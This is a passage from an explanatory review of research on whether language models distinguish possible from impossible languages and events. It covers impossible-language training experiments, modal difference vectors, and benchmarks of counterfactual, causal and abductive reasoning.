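Mohammadi, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Language Re-generation*, tested the idea by taking GPT-2 models that Kallini's team had trained on impossible languages and training them further to turn altered sentences back into English. On spoken sentences of about 12 words, the models restored roughly 29% of partially reversed sentences exactly, 23% of randomly shuffled ones and 17% of locally shuffled ones. Their scores for recovering grammatical links between words, on a scale from 0 to 1, were 0.67, 0.51 and 0.53 respectively. On literary sentences of more than 40 words, the models almost never restored a random shuffle. Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that recovery gets harder as locality breaks down. The results on long sentences support this conclusion, but on short ones the models exactly restored more random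 shuffles than local ones.

Leivada and colleagues object to comparing the models with people. The usual explanation for locality in people is limited memory: by the time a listener reaches the second of two related words, they have begun to forget the first. A transformer can still access the earlier word directly. The same languages might therefore be hard for people and transformers for unrelated reasons. Leivada and colleagues also consider Kallini's ranking of languages from less to more impossible arbitrary, since there is no theory of how much more impossible one unattested grammar is than another, and nobody tested the altered sentences on people.

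### Counting or distance

The languages with displaced verb endings matter most for Chomsky's argument because they isolate the kind of rule his theory excludes. In *Kallini et al. (2024) do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones*, Hunter (2024) found a flaw in the comparison.

Hunter starts from the way English forms questions. "The dog will bark" becomes "Will the dog bark?", which seems to move the third word to the front. Applied to "The dog in the corner will bark", that rule would produce "In the dog the corner will bark?" Moving the first "will" also fails, because "The dog that will chase the cat will bark" becomes "Will the dog that will chase the cat bark?", with the second "will" at the front. Moving the last "will" fails on "The dog in the corner will chase the dog that will bark". The correct rule depends on phrases, which linguists call constituents. It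 moves the "will" that belongs to the main clause, however many words come before it. Rules of this kind are found throughout human languages, and they often connect words that are far apart.

In the control language the ending is right next to the verb, while in the impossible language it is four words away and can be found only by counting. GPT-2 might therefore have done worse on the impossible language because of the distance alone. Linguists claim that people locate distant connections by phrases rather than by counting, and have never claimed that people find such connections impossible.

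A fairer test would put the ending at a distance in both languages:

| Ending placed by counting four words | Ending placed after the object of the verb |
|---|---|
| She open the letter on Monday S | She open the letter S on Monday |
| She open it with a small S silver knife | She open it S with a small silver knife |

If networks learned the right-hand language more easily, they would show the human preference. Hunter proposed this comparison but did not run it, and he warned that building the text would require decisions about sentence structure on which linguists disagree. His objection does not apply to the shuffled and reversed languages, but it means the 2024 experiment does not show whether GPT-2 has anything like the human aversion to counting.

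### Beyond English

If the preference for real languages comes from how networks learn, it should appear in languages other than English. *Anything Goes?* (2025) trained GPT-2 small on 12 languages from four families. The model largely separated real languages from their impossible counterparts. Leivada and colleagues mention one exception, an impossible version of Italian with slightly lower perplexity than real Italian. *Anything Goes?* concluded that models have some human-like biases, but weaker ones than people do.

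Ziv, Lan and Chemla reached a more negative result in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*. They trained GPT-2 from scratch on Wikipedia text in Danish, English, Finnish, French, German, Greek, Hebrew, Italian and Russian, and on six altered versions of each. One of their new rules swaps the first and third tokens, so that "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" becomes "Ideas green colorless sleep furiously". They left out the random shuffle, the only irreversible rule.

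The network had lower average perplexity on the real language in 28 of the 54 comparisons, which is not significantly different from the 27 expected by chance (p = 0.892). However, the results varied by rule. Perplexity was lower on the real language in eight of nine comparisons when the rule exchanged neighbouring tokens, but in only two of nine each for full reversal and the swap of first and third tokens. For the other three rules combined, it was lower in 16 of 27.

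The team also found that Russian and Italian, in both their original and altered versions, were harder for GPT-2 than any altered version of the other seven languages. If difficulty for GPT-2 determined which languages humans could have, scrambled Danish would be a better candidate than ordinary Russian.

This is good evidence against a general preference for real languages, but it has two weaknesses. Counting wins treats a tiny difference the same as a large one, and many of the pairs of learning curves were nearly identical. Each of the 81 texts may also have been used for only one training run, since the reported computing time was about 81 hours at one hour per run, so chance could have decided some of the closest cases. The setup differed from Kallini's in how it split text into tokens, the size and source of the text, and the training schedule. Ziv and colleagues admit that such choices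 could reverse the results, but argue that learning curves shouldn't be so sensitive to these choices if the curves really showed what makes a language possible.

The network's design may also matter. Wang and Ma (2026), in *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition*, trained GPT-2 and LSTMs on natural and altered English. GPT-2's final training error on fully reversed sentences was up to 2.25 times its error on natural ones, while the LSTMs showed little difference between languages. That could help explain why Mitchell and Bowers, who used an LSTM, found no gap. But the experiment had only one run per condition. Its large gap for reversal also conflicts with the small gap Kallini and colleagues found in the same kind of model.

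### What happens with larger models

GPT-2 is tiny by current standards. *Scaling Makes It Possible* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to the Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 model families, with models of up to 14 billion parameters. The table shows how much higher, in percent, each model's perplexity was on an altered language than on the matching control.

| Altered language | GPT-2 (0.1 billion) | Llama 3.2 (1 billion) | Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion) | Qwen2.5 (14 billion) |
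|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial reversal | 9.9% | 7.6% | 6.9% | 5.5% | 2.9% |
| Verb ending four words later | 32.9% | 14.5% | 13.2% | 2.2% | 1.2% |
| Even-odd | 30.3% | 17.0% | 15.0% | 13.3% | 10.1% |
| Fixed shuffle | 58.3% | 39.3% | 36.6% | 21.8% | 17.0% |
| Random shuffle | 83.9% | 88.2% | 91.8% | 33.6% | 39.3% |

For every reversible rule, the gap was smaller in the larger model of each family. Both Llama models did very slightly better on fully reversed English than on the control. Jia and colleagues conclude that large models can master impossible languages, as Chomsky said, and that the earlier evidence against Chomsky came from models that were too small.

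Jia and colleagues' training method makes that conclusion much weaker. Kallini's networks were trained from scratch, but Llama and Qwen had already been trained on about 9 trillion and 18 trillion tokens. Jia and colleagues then fine-tuned them on about 10 million words of altered text. Because the models had seen around a million times as much ordinary text as altered text, they could build on their English and learn only how the altered text differed, instead of learning a whole language. An English-speaking adult can likewise learn Pig Latin in an afternoon, but that doesn't show that a baby could learn it as a first language. Jia and colleagues do not make clear whether their GPT-2 started from scratch, so Llama and Qwen may differ from it in prior training as well as size.

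Size also does not fully explain the differences among the pretrained models. The smallest Qwen model, with half a billion parameters, had a smaller gap than the Llama model six times its size on every altered language in the table. Differences in training text, design and how the models split words could all contribute.

Unlike the gaps for the other rules, the gap for the random shuffle grew with model size within each family, from 88.2% to 91.8% in Llama and from 33.6% to 39.3% in Qwen. This is expected for a language with no rule to learn. Larger models predict ordinary English better partly because they make fuller use of word order, and word order carries no information in randomly shuffled text.

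Jia and colleagues explain their results by proposing that larger models rely less on grammar and more on meaning. But a model that had simply learned to undo each rule for changing the word order would produce the same perplexities. They classify a language as keeping its meaning exactly when its rule is reversible, so comparing the languages can't distinguish the two explanations.

### What single sentences reveal

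Leivada and colleagues instead measured the surprisal that already trained models assigned to single sentences. They expected ungrammatical sentences, like the one ending in "water cold", to score highest, but grammatical ones like "cold laptops" scored higher in all eight models. Sentences like "cold tears" also scored higher than the ungrammatical ones in one smaller model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, and about the same in the other seven.

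All eight models gave higher surprisal to each kind of faulty sentence than to normal sentences with a less common phrase, such as "cold beer". However, surprisal did not reveal the kind of fault. Earlier studies compared only grammatical with ungrammatical sentences, so any rise in surprisal looked like knowledge of grammar.

This weakens a common argument for the models' grammatical knowledge, but it doesn't show that they lack it. A model could represent errors of grammar and errors of sense separately and still give both a low probability. The experiment also tested only one kind of grammatical error, a noun placed before its adjective, which is normal in Spanish and other languages that the models had probably seen.

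### What each side concludes

Bowers and Mitchell argue that if a network can learn a language that people cannot, it is a wrong model of human learning. They point out that GPT-2 learned several of Kallini's languages almost as easily as English, including a partly reversed one modelled on their own. They don't count its failures as evidence that it learns as people do. The random shuffle has no pattern to learn, and the fixed shuffle amounts to a separate scrambled language for every sentence length, which would be hard for any learner. They also cite the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that a learning method that does well on some kinds of data must do badly on others, so it is no surprise that networks learn some languages badly. They add that language models need many orders of magnitude more text than an infant does.

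Futrell and Mahowald (2026), who co-authored Kallini's study, replied to this and other criticism in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, published in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*. They maintain that every impossible variant in the study was harder to learn than English, not just two of them. The two sides are describing the same curves here, but they disagree about how large a gap has to be before it matters.

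Their more important reply is that a model can teach linguists something without being limited to human languages, and that it is not clear people are limited to them either. In the experiment by Musso and colleagues, participants learned the impossible variant of Italian about as accurately and as quickly as the real one. If learning an impossible language this well disqualifies a network as a model of human language, the same standard would seem to disqualify the participants.

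The reply works against anyone who treats successful learning as proof of an alien mind, but less well against the full theory, which allows that an adult can solve an unnatural grammar as a puzzle. The theory predicts that people learn natural and unnatural rules differently, and the response times and brain scans showed a difference. The closest equivalent in networks is the internal analysis by Kallini and colleagues, who found the same mechanism for natural and counted verb endings. But that analysis traced how the network tracks singular and plural, not how it counts, and it used the pair of languages that Hunter criticised.

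Kallini and Potts propose replacing pass-or-fail tests on impossible languages with a cycle of research. Linguists first collect clear cases of possible and impossible languages, including pairs like Hunter's. Researchers train models on them, work out which biases explain the successes and failures, and state how each bias might correspond to something in people. They then make the models more like human learners and test them again. For example, restricting a model's memory might strengthen its preference for locality. If that made counting rules harder to learn while leaving real grammar easy, it would be evidence that memory limits help to shape human languages. Mismatches would also be useful, because they would show which biases a general learner lacks.

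This is the more productive use of the method regardless of who is right about GPT-2, but it requires better human data. Until researchers know which rules children cannot acquire, they can adjust a model to fit linguists' theories but can't check that it fits children.

### Whether an unusual learner can explain

If the critics are right about the experiments, and networks learn counting rules as readily as real grammar, then networks are unlike children. They may still be able to explain, because in people, too, the ability to acquire a language is different from the ability to explain it. The adults who learned to put "not" after the third word of an Italian sentence did not lose any understanding by learning the rule. A two-year-old who could never acquire that rule as part of a first language cannot say that such a language is impossible, or why. Linguists reached that conclusion by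 describing impossible languages and reasoning about them, using abilities that go well beyond the limits of language acquisition.

Leivada and colleagues also argue that if "incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible" means that a model could learn to use impossible concepts from a text full of them, the essay's charge is true but trivial, because people can do the same. Readers of fantasy, for example, learn what a basilisk does without coming to believe that basilisks exist.

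The results matter more for Piantadosi's claim that a trained network is itself a theory of human language. Such a theory should help explain why no known language forms negatives by counting words. If a network learns a language like that as easily as English, its success with English does nothing to explain why we know of none. In that case, Chomsky's comparison with a physicist whose theory covers both what happens and what can't happen is fair, but the complaint is about what linguists can explain by pointing to the network. Perplexity on reversed English doesn't show whether the network itself can explain why an apple falls.

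## Whether models separate the impossible from the unlikely

"Someone chilled a drink using fire" is grammatical English, so a model could master English grammar and still treat the event as no stranger than chilling a drink with snow. Chomsky and colleagues' broader claim is that language models cannot distinguish the possible from the impossible. Researchers have tested this with short descriptions of events. Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, sort such descriptions into four modal categories:

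| Modal category | Chilling a drink using... | What defines it |
|---|---|---|
| Probable | ice | Possible and commonplace |
| Improbable | snow | Possible but not commonplace |
| Impossible | fire | Breaks a law of nature |
| Inconceivable | yesterday | Makes too little sense for the question of possibility to arise |

Fire might chill drinks in a world with different physics, but no change in physics would make yesterday something a person could use on a drink.

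### What sentence probabilities show

The simplest test is to compare the probabilities a model assigns to two sentences. But a familiar falsehood can be more probable than an unfamiliar truth, and the training text includes plenty of fiction. People also report unusual events more readily than routine ones. And a sentence can have a low probability for reasons unrelated to the event it describes, such as a rare word or, as Leivada and colleagues found, a grammatical error.

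Researchers therefore compare nearly identical sentences. *Event knowledge in large language models* (Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues, 2022) tested five early models, including BERT and GPT-2. In pairs like "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher", the models almost always gave the first sentence a higher probability. Both sentences contain the same words, so a model has to take account of who did what. In pairs like "The nanny tutored the boy" and its reverse, where both sentences are possible, the models gave the likelier version a higher probability less consistently, though still more often than chance.

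However, a teacher buying a laptop is typical as well as possible, so a model could choose that sentence because it describes a familiar kind of event, without detecting that the other event is impossible. A harder test compares an impossible event with a possible one that hardly ever happens.

Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, ran that test on dozens of models that had only been pretrained. They also varied how closely the deciding word was related to the rest of the sentence. One set of sentences began "The cure for the disease was discovered by the". The table shows how often two of the models gave the possible sentence the higher probability, across 154 English pairs of each kind. Guessing would give 50%.

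| Possible ending | Impossible ending | Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters) | Llama 3.1 (8 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| doctor (typical) | stamp (unrelated) | 100% | 100% |
| doctor (typical) | medication (related) | 93.5% | 98.1% |
| patient (unusual, related) | stamp (unrelated) | 97.4% | 97.4% |
| patient (unusual, related) | medication (related) | 72.9% | 79.4% |
| guest (unusual, unrelated) | stamp (unrelated) | 74.8% | 79.4% |
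| guest (unusual, unrelated) | medication (related) | 16.8% | 31.0% |

On the comparison in the last row, every model scored below 50% in English, and the best scored 42.6%. Larger models did no better. In the Pythia family, the smallest model, with 14 million parameters, scored 29.7%, and the largest, with 12 billion, scored 29.0%. On the comparison between "doctor" and "medication", the same two models scored 60.6% and 92.3%.

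Michaelov and colleagues conclude that models may be relying on typicality and related words rather than on knowledge of the world. Their results are good evidence that related words sway a model's predictions, but weaker evidence of what the model knows, because related words sway people's predictions too. In an earlier experiment that the paper describes, people read about a visitor who got into an art museum after waiting in a long "line", "painting" or "toothbrush". Readers anticipated "painting" more strongly than "toothbrush", although the two are equally impossible and the readers presumably knew that nobody can wait in a painting.

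The experiment has other limits. Common words raised a sentence's probability, which Michaelov and colleagues acknowledge as a possible confound. Their impossible sentences were also all of one type, in which a lifeless thing does something only a living thing can do.

Hu, Sosa and Ullman studied all four categories in 2025. People rated impossible and inconceivable events as about equally unlikely but readily told them apart, so the difference seems to them to be one of kind, not degree. Language models also separated the two categories, assigning lower probabilities to inconceivable sentences. But if both kinds of event have practically no chance of happening, the gap between the sentences' probabilities must partly reflect something other than the events' likelihood, such as how badly "yesterday" fits after "using".

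### Modal difference vectors

Lepori and colleagues looked inside the models instead. As a network processes a sentence, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The researchers used these to find a direction that separates two categories, such as probable and impossible:

1. Take pairs of sentences that differ only in the words that decide the category.
2. Run each sentence through the model separately and record one layer's activations at the final full stop.
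3. Subtract the activations for the impossible sentence from those for the probable one.
4. Average these differences over all the pairs. The result is a modal difference vector.
5. To classify a new pair, project each sentence onto the vector: multiply its activations by the matching numbers in the vector and add up the products. The sentence with the higher total counts as the probable one.

Subtraction removes much of what the two sentences share, such as their topic, and averaging reduces the quirks of individual pairs. Real activations contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two invented numbers per sentence are enough to show the arithmetic:

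| Pair | Probable | Impossible | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chill a drink using ice / fire | (5, 2) | (1, 3) | (4, −1) |
| Bake a cake inside an oven / a freezer | (4, 6) | (2, 5) | (2, 1) |
| Average (the vector) | | | (3, 0) |

Suppose the activations are (6, 1) for "clean a car" and (2, 4) for "clean a cloud". The totals are 3 × 6 + 0 × 1 = 18 for the car and 3 × 2 + 0 × 4 = 6 for the cloud, so the method correctly picks the car as the probable case.

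The team built a vector for each of the six pairs of categories in each of 11 models, using only sentences from Hu's study, and then tested the vectors on sentences from three other studies. In models with at least two billion parameters, the vectors matched or beat sentence probability on every pair those studies covered, sometimes by a wide margin. Brown University's *Do AI language models ‘understand’ the real world?* (2026), an announcement of the research, reports that the vectors were roughly 85% accurate even at distinguishing improbable events from impossible ones.

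The vectors also reliably classified the kind of pair on which sentence probability had failed in Michaelov's experiment. The models therefore contained the information needed to separate these sentences, even though their output probabilities ranked them in the wrong order. A simpler method, based on the main directions in which activations vary across ordinary text, also did well on these pairs but failed on Kauf's reversed sentences, which the vectors could classify.

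The tests on new sentences cover some distinctions better than others. Hu's impossible sentences break laws of physics, and the vectors also worked on events that are impossible for other reasons, such as a person about to be born with two wings. But Lepori and colleagues class a cure discovered by a medication as inconceivable, whereas Michaelov and colleagues call it impossible. The vectors' success on Michaelov's pairs is therefore success at identifying nonsense rather than broken laws of nature. None of the three outside studies included both impossible and inconceivable events, so the vector for that distinction was never tested on new pairs.

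### Which distinctions come first

The distinctions appeared in the same order as models grew larger, as training progressed, and from a network's first layers to its later ones. Models first separated inconceivable events from the rest, then probable events from impossible ones, then probable from improbable, and finally improbable from impossible. Young children also struggle with that last distinction, though the causes may differ.

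The vectors worked less well in models with fewer than two billion parameters, where they were worse than sentence probability at separating probable events from inconceivable ones. The threshold is approximate. Four of the six smaller models were versions of GPT-2, from 2019, and the five larger models were much newer, so better training may account for part of the improvement.

### Cases on which people disagree

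People don't always agree on what is possible. Lepori and colleagues used answers from adults who had judged whether events such as staying awake for five days were possible. They fitted two simple statistical models to predict the share of people answering "possible" for a sentence, one from the sentence's position along three of the vectors and one from its probability alone. Each prediction was for a sentence left out of the fitting. The table gives the results for Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters.

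| Someone is about to... | People answering "possible" | Predicted from the vectors | Predicted from sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean a road | 97% | 94% | 62% |
| clean a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
| stay awake for 5 hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| stay awake for 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| stay awake for 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

Sentence probability barely distinguishes staying awake for five hours from staying awake for five years. The vectors put the three durations in the right order, with the disputed case in the middle, but they place five years closer to possible than people do.

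In Brown University's announcement, Lepori says the models assigned roughly 50% probability when people were evenly split. But those percentages come from the statistical model that the researchers fitted to human answers. They show that a language model's activations contain enough information to predict where people will disagree, but not that the language model would express doubt if asked.

### Changing what a model writes

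A direction in a network's activations might have no effect on what the model writes. To check, Lepori and colleagues added a vector, multiplied by five, to the activations of two small models as they completed 30 sentence openings. For "Someone fed the child with a", the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 normally produced endings such as "spoon" and "bottle of milk". It produced "song", "video game" and "snake" when steered towards the impossible, and "smile" and "good thing" when steered towards the inconceivable.

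Steering worked less well in other cases. When steered towards the impossible, the same model wrote about measuring furniture with a "laser", which is possible and common among builders. Llama 3.2 still gave an ordinary answer when steered towards the inconceivable, writing about hitting a ball with a "bat".

The researchers call this evidence preliminary, and their scoring method is a weakness. They measured the steered text's surprisal, which is higher when the unaltered model assigns the text a lower probability. It rose from improbable to impossible to inconceivable, as they had predicted. But surprisal had proved unreliable for telling these categories apart, and many kinds of interference with a network would raise it. They compared the steered model only with the unaltered one. Adding random vectors of the same size would have shown how much of the effect came from the disturbance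 itself.

### Contradictions and grammar

*When Language Describes the Impossible* (Lee, 2026) extended the approach to other senses of "could not" by testing Gemma 3, a model with 4 billion parameters, on logical and conceptual puzzles. The 85 prompts came from 17 cases, such as a figure that is both a perfect square and a perfect circle. Each case had four problematic versions and one coherent version, such as a square drawn inside a circle. The model had to label each prompt as coherent, a contradiction, a paradox or underdetermined.

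It chose the expected label for 47 of the 85 prompts (55.3%). It called 58 prompts paradoxes, including half of the direct contradictions and 8 of the 17 coherent statements. Some of these errors are debatable. For example, Lee labels as a paradox a statement about a barber who shaves all and only the villagers who don't shave themselves. If the barber is a villager, no such barber can exist, so "contradiction" would be a reasonable answer.

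Lee also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations, to separate coherent prompts from the others just before the model answered. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on the two groups, was 0.79 on cases not used in training. The model's own answers, reduced to the same two groups, scored 0.67. As with the event sentences, the distinction was clearer in the activations than in the output. But the coherent prompts were always the control versions, so the probe may have picked up another difference between controls and puzzles. Lee didn't test whether the model used the information, and says the results do not establish a single concept of impossibility.

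Leivada and colleagues found that surprisal mixes errors of grammar with errors of sense, but networks can represent grammar largely apart from plausibility. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) reports a test of probes that were trained to recognise grammatical sentences using only plausible examples. Their accuracy changed only slightly on implausible sentences, though it should have fallen a lot if they had merely been detecting that something was odd.

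### Whether the model knows why

These experiments count against the claim that language models are incapable by design of distinguishing the possible from the impossible, at least for everyday events. But the largest model that Lepori and colleagues examined had 13 billion parameters, which is small compared with the more than a trillion that Brown University says today's models have. Larger models might distinguish the two more sharply or represent the difference in another way. Testing this would require building the same vectors in those models.

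The experiments also don't show that a model represents why an event is impossible. Lepori and colleagues found that a sentence's position along the vector separating improbable from impossible events was related to people's ratings of how likely the event seemed, how easy it was to picture, whether the sentence made sense and how grammatical it was. Because so many features were involved, the researchers could not say exactly what the vector measures. They suggest testing it on sentences that each break a different physical principle, which would help to show which constraints a model has learned.

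Even the drink example shows how sorting events differs from explaining them. Some caravan refrigerators burn propane and use the heat to drive the cooling, so fire can chill a drink. Someone who understands why a flame normally warms a drink can work out what kind of device would reverse the result. A vector that places the sentence among the impossible ones matches most people's first judgment but doesn't supply that reasoning.

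## Question-answering tests of counterfactuals, causes and elimination

When a model answers in words, it can give a reason along with its verdict, and researchers can check both. Anyone can use this method to test the prediction in the 2023 essay by Chomsky and colleagues that a program may misread "John is too stubborn to talk to" to mean that John will not talk.

### Which readings a sentence allows

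A user of the forum MetaFilter tried the sentence on ChatGPT the morning the essay appeared and posted the result in the thread *Contemporary AIs "differ profoundly from how humans reason"* (2023). ChatGPT answered that John is unwilling to listen to others or change his opinions, and that communicating with him is difficult or impossible. This answer is close to the correct reading and avoids the predicted mistake. But it was only one reply, and it paraphrased the sentence without explaining its grammar.

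Repeating the test on a current model would reveal little, because the answer is probably in its training data. Chomsky used the sentence in his book *Knowledge of Language* (1986), and the essay gives both the right and wrong readings. Researchers usually avoid this problem, called contamination, by writing new sentences with a similar structure.

*Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026) describes a test of this kind, using sentences in which a verb has an unspoken subject. In "Mary persuaded John to leave", John is the one who would leave, but in "Mary promised John to leave", it is Mary, although John's name is closer to "leave". The model must pick the right person in 48 items, split evenly among English, Chinese and German. Errors were concentrated in sentences like the one with "promised", where the unspoken subject is the subject of the main clause. These sentences are simpler than the essay's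 example about John, in which the model must work out both who is talking and who is being talked to. The essay's prediction of trouble with unspoken subjects was therefore right, even though ChatGPT could handle that example.

Models can also go wrong by settling on one reading when a sentence allows two. In a question from *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), a test of literary and linguistic analysis, someone announces a lot of backstory and gets the reply "Drop the lore man." The reply could mean "tell me the backstory" or "leave it out". A good answer mentions both, but models often gave only one. They also missed changes of tense and alterations to well-known literary passages, and gave the familiar interpretation even though the altered text no longer supported it.

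The essay based its prediction on the claim that these programs "cannot explain the rules of English syntax". *Large Linguistic Models* (2023), in a version from February 2025, reports a direct test of that ability. The models had to separate the readings of ambiguous sentences, identify types of recursion and movement, draw tree diagrams and solve puzzles about sound patterns. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, did far better than GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, and could produce correct analyses in the style of Chomsky's own school. Murphy, Leivada and colleagues, in *Fundamental Principles of Linguistic Structure Are Not Represented by ChatGPT*, reached the opposite conclusion about a slightly later model, o3-mini-high. It passed easy tests, such as counting the letters in "strawberry", but failed to generalise basic rules of phrase structure. The two results are compatible, since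 a model can analyse many sentences correctly and still apply a rule inconsistently. But o1's correct analyses are hard to reconcile with the essay's unqualified claim that these programs cannot explain syntax.

### Familiar tasks with altered rules

A more systematic way round contamination is to keep a familiar task and change one of its rules. Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues did this in *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023). One of their tasks was addition in base 9, where the digits run from 0 to 8 and "10" stands for nine. To add 27 and 62:

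1. In the right-hand column, 7 + 2 is nine. Write 0 and carry 1.
2. In the next column, 2 + 6 + 1 is again nine. Write 0 and carry 1.
3. The answer is 100.

A model that recites ordinary arithmetic gives 89, which cannot be right, because base 9 has no digit 9.

Wu and colleagues built eleven altered versions of familiar tasks. These included chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped, programs in a version of Python that counts positions from one instead of zero, and chords on a guitar with unusual tuning. They also asked simpler questions to check that the models understood the new rules. GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM 2 usually did better than chance on the altered tasks but clearly worse than on the originals. Wu and colleagues concluded that the models had some general skill but also relied on procedures specific to the usual version of each task.

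That describes the models of 2023. Reasoning models can write out each carry before answering, so they have much less need to recall a whole sum from memory. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave base-7 and base-10 problems to eight open-weight reasoning models from the DeepSeek-R1-Distill, Qwen3-Thinking and GPT-OSS families. The numbers had up to ten digits, and each model tried every problem 32 times. Models with similar accuracy on the first attempt sometimes differed greatly in how many problems they solved at least once in 32 attempts.

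Repeated attempts matter for Wu's question because they can separate two kinds of error. Suppose two models each get half of their first attempts right. One always solves the same half of the problems and never solves the rest, so after 32 attempts at each problem it has still solved only half. The other has a 50% chance of solving any problem on each attempt, so the probability that it fails a given problem 32 times is (1/2)³², less than one in four billion. A model that fell back on base 10 out of habit would behave like the first, while one that knew the rule but sometimes made a carrying error would behave like the second. Most tests in this area report only a single accuracy score, which can't distinguish the two.

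### Might, must and if

Base 9 changes a rule of notation. Words such as "might", "must" and "if" test possibility more directly. Wesley Holliday, Matthew Mandelkern and Cedegao Zhang, in *Conditional and Modal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), asked 29 models whether conclusions containing these words followed from their premises. Here is an inference of a kind they tested:

- Either the keys are in the drawer, or they must be in the car.
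- It is not the case that the keys must be in the car.
- Therefore, the keys are in the drawer.

The argument is invalid, though it looks like elimination between two options, because the second premise does not rule out the car. That premise means only that nobody can yet be sure the keys are there, which is true whenever the drawer is unopened. The argument would be valid if "must" were removed from both premises. To see the difference, a reasoner has to distinguish "is not" from "need not be".

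All 29 models made some basic mistakes with conditionals or modal words. The best ones also contradicted themselves, accepting one inference and rejecting another that is valid exactly when the first is. This inconsistency is the more damaging finding because it doesn't depend on which theory of "must" is correct. Asking the models to reason step by step reduced the errors. Because the study predates most reasoning models, it is better evidence about where such mistakes occur than about how often current models make them.

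### Causes and counterfactuals

For questions about causes, researchers can calculate the right answer in advance. Zhijing Jin and colleagues did so in *CLadder* (2023), a set of about 10,000 yes-or-no questions covering all three of Pearl's levels. In each question, the model is given a small invented world and some probabilities, and has to say, for example, whether an action would make an outcome more likely. GPT-4 answered about 70% correctly, compared with 50% for guessing, when prompted to write down the causal graph and the formula before calculating.

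*CounterBench* (2025) focuses on counterfactual questions. Without special instructions, most models did no better than chance, and the best, Gemini 1.5 Flash, scored 68.0%. GPT-4o mini gave the same answer to every question of some types. The prompt from *CLadder* helped little, though GPT-4o reached 75.8% with it. Faulty reasoning caused 86% of the errors, even when the model had set up the causal graph correctly.

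These models are now outdated, but a later experiment, *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025), located the difficulty more exactly by turning the questions into computer programs with hidden values. For example, a program might pick a hidden whole number r between 1 and 9, then print x + r if the input x is even and x × r if x is odd. On one run, the input was 4 and the program printed 7. The question is what it would have printed on that run if the input had been 5.

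1. Work back from what happened: 4 + r = 7, so r was 3.
2. Change the input to 5 and nothing else.
3. Run the program again with the same r: 5 × 3 = 15.

A question about an intervention on the same program would supply r = 3 at the start and ask only for the last two steps. The reasoning models o4-mini and QwQ-32B were nearly perfect on questions about interventions but got fewer than half of the true counterfactuals right. Models without reasoning training mostly scored below 10% on counterfactuals about programs with a certain kind of loop, but could score above 70% on the matching interventions. So the models could follow a changed program forward, but they often failed to infer, from what had happened, the hidden fact that they should have held fixed. That first step is called abduction. The apple example in the essay also needs it, because one must know what else was acting on this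 apple to say what it would have done without gravity.

A model has nothing to recall about an invented program, but when a question is about a real subject, its knowledge can help or get in the way. In *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025), GPT-4o and GPT-5 scored between 90% and 100% on questions about causes when the premise agreed with what they already knew. Premises that contradict the facts are harder, and *The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) cites that paper among the evidence that models often revert to real-world facts. Its own benchmark, WhatIfBench, consists of 220 open questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never been widely adopted. These questions have no single correct answer, so the benchmark grades how an answer gets from the premise to its conclusions.

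A grading model, GPT-5.4, breaks each answer into causally linked claims and checks whether the answer supports each link. It separately marks the answer against criteria written for that question, such as staying with the premise and covering the main mechanisms. The final score is the average of the two parts. GPT-5.5 scored 65.94 on the first and 63.31 on the second.

| Model | Final score (out of 100) | Weak answers that drifted from the premise | Weak answers with a causal gap |
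|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 64.6 | 14.5% | 49.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.1 | 30.3% | 60.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.3 | 38.8% | 61.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.1 | 35.5% | 70.3% |
| Qwen3 Max | 52.3 | 38.8% | 59.9% |
| GLM-5.1 | 52.0 | 38.6% | 66.5% |

Among weak answers, meaning those that scored below 60, the most common fault in every model was a causal gap, in which the answer gives a plausible consequence without showing how the changed premise would lead to it. One answer can have several faults. Every model handled causal links better in science and technology than in history and society. An explanation with a missing link is still an attempt at explanation, so these results are stronger evidence that the models reason poorly about counterfactuals than that they cannot reason about them at all.

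The scores are also hard to interpret. Human auditors judged about one in ten of the causal links extracted by the grading model, GPT-5.4, to be invalid, so grading errors may account for some of the lost points. GPT-5.4 also comes from the same company as the top-scoring model, though its final scores correlated well with human judges' scores (0.83, compared with 0.94 between the judges). The grade for causal links measures whether an answer is coherent, not whether it is true, so a coherent account based on false physics could score well.

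### Proposing and choosing explanations

Abduction has its own benchmarks. *Wiring the 'Why'*, a survey of the field by Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026), divides abduction into proposing hypotheses and choosing among them. They tested 11 models on both: three sizes of Qwen2.5, two of Qwen3, two of Llama 3.1, and Llama 3.3, DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4.

Medical diagnosis shows the difference most clearly. When the models ranked a given list of possible diseases, the best model put the right disease first in 79.75% of cases and in its top three in 98.7%. When they had to name diseases without a list, the best model included the right one among its three suggestions in only 63.0%. The list accounts for much of the higher accuracy because it already leaves out nearly everything that could not be the answer.

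Models choose less accurately as the evidence gets longer. On short everyday stories, where the task is to pick the likelier cause or the sentence that best connects two events, the best models scored 87% to 88%. The best score was 68.0% on a set of murder mysteries and 42.9% on True Detective, a collection of longer detective puzzles. The best model scored below the human average on all four selection tasks that had one. The gap was small on True Detective, whose creators reported that human solvers averaged about 47%.

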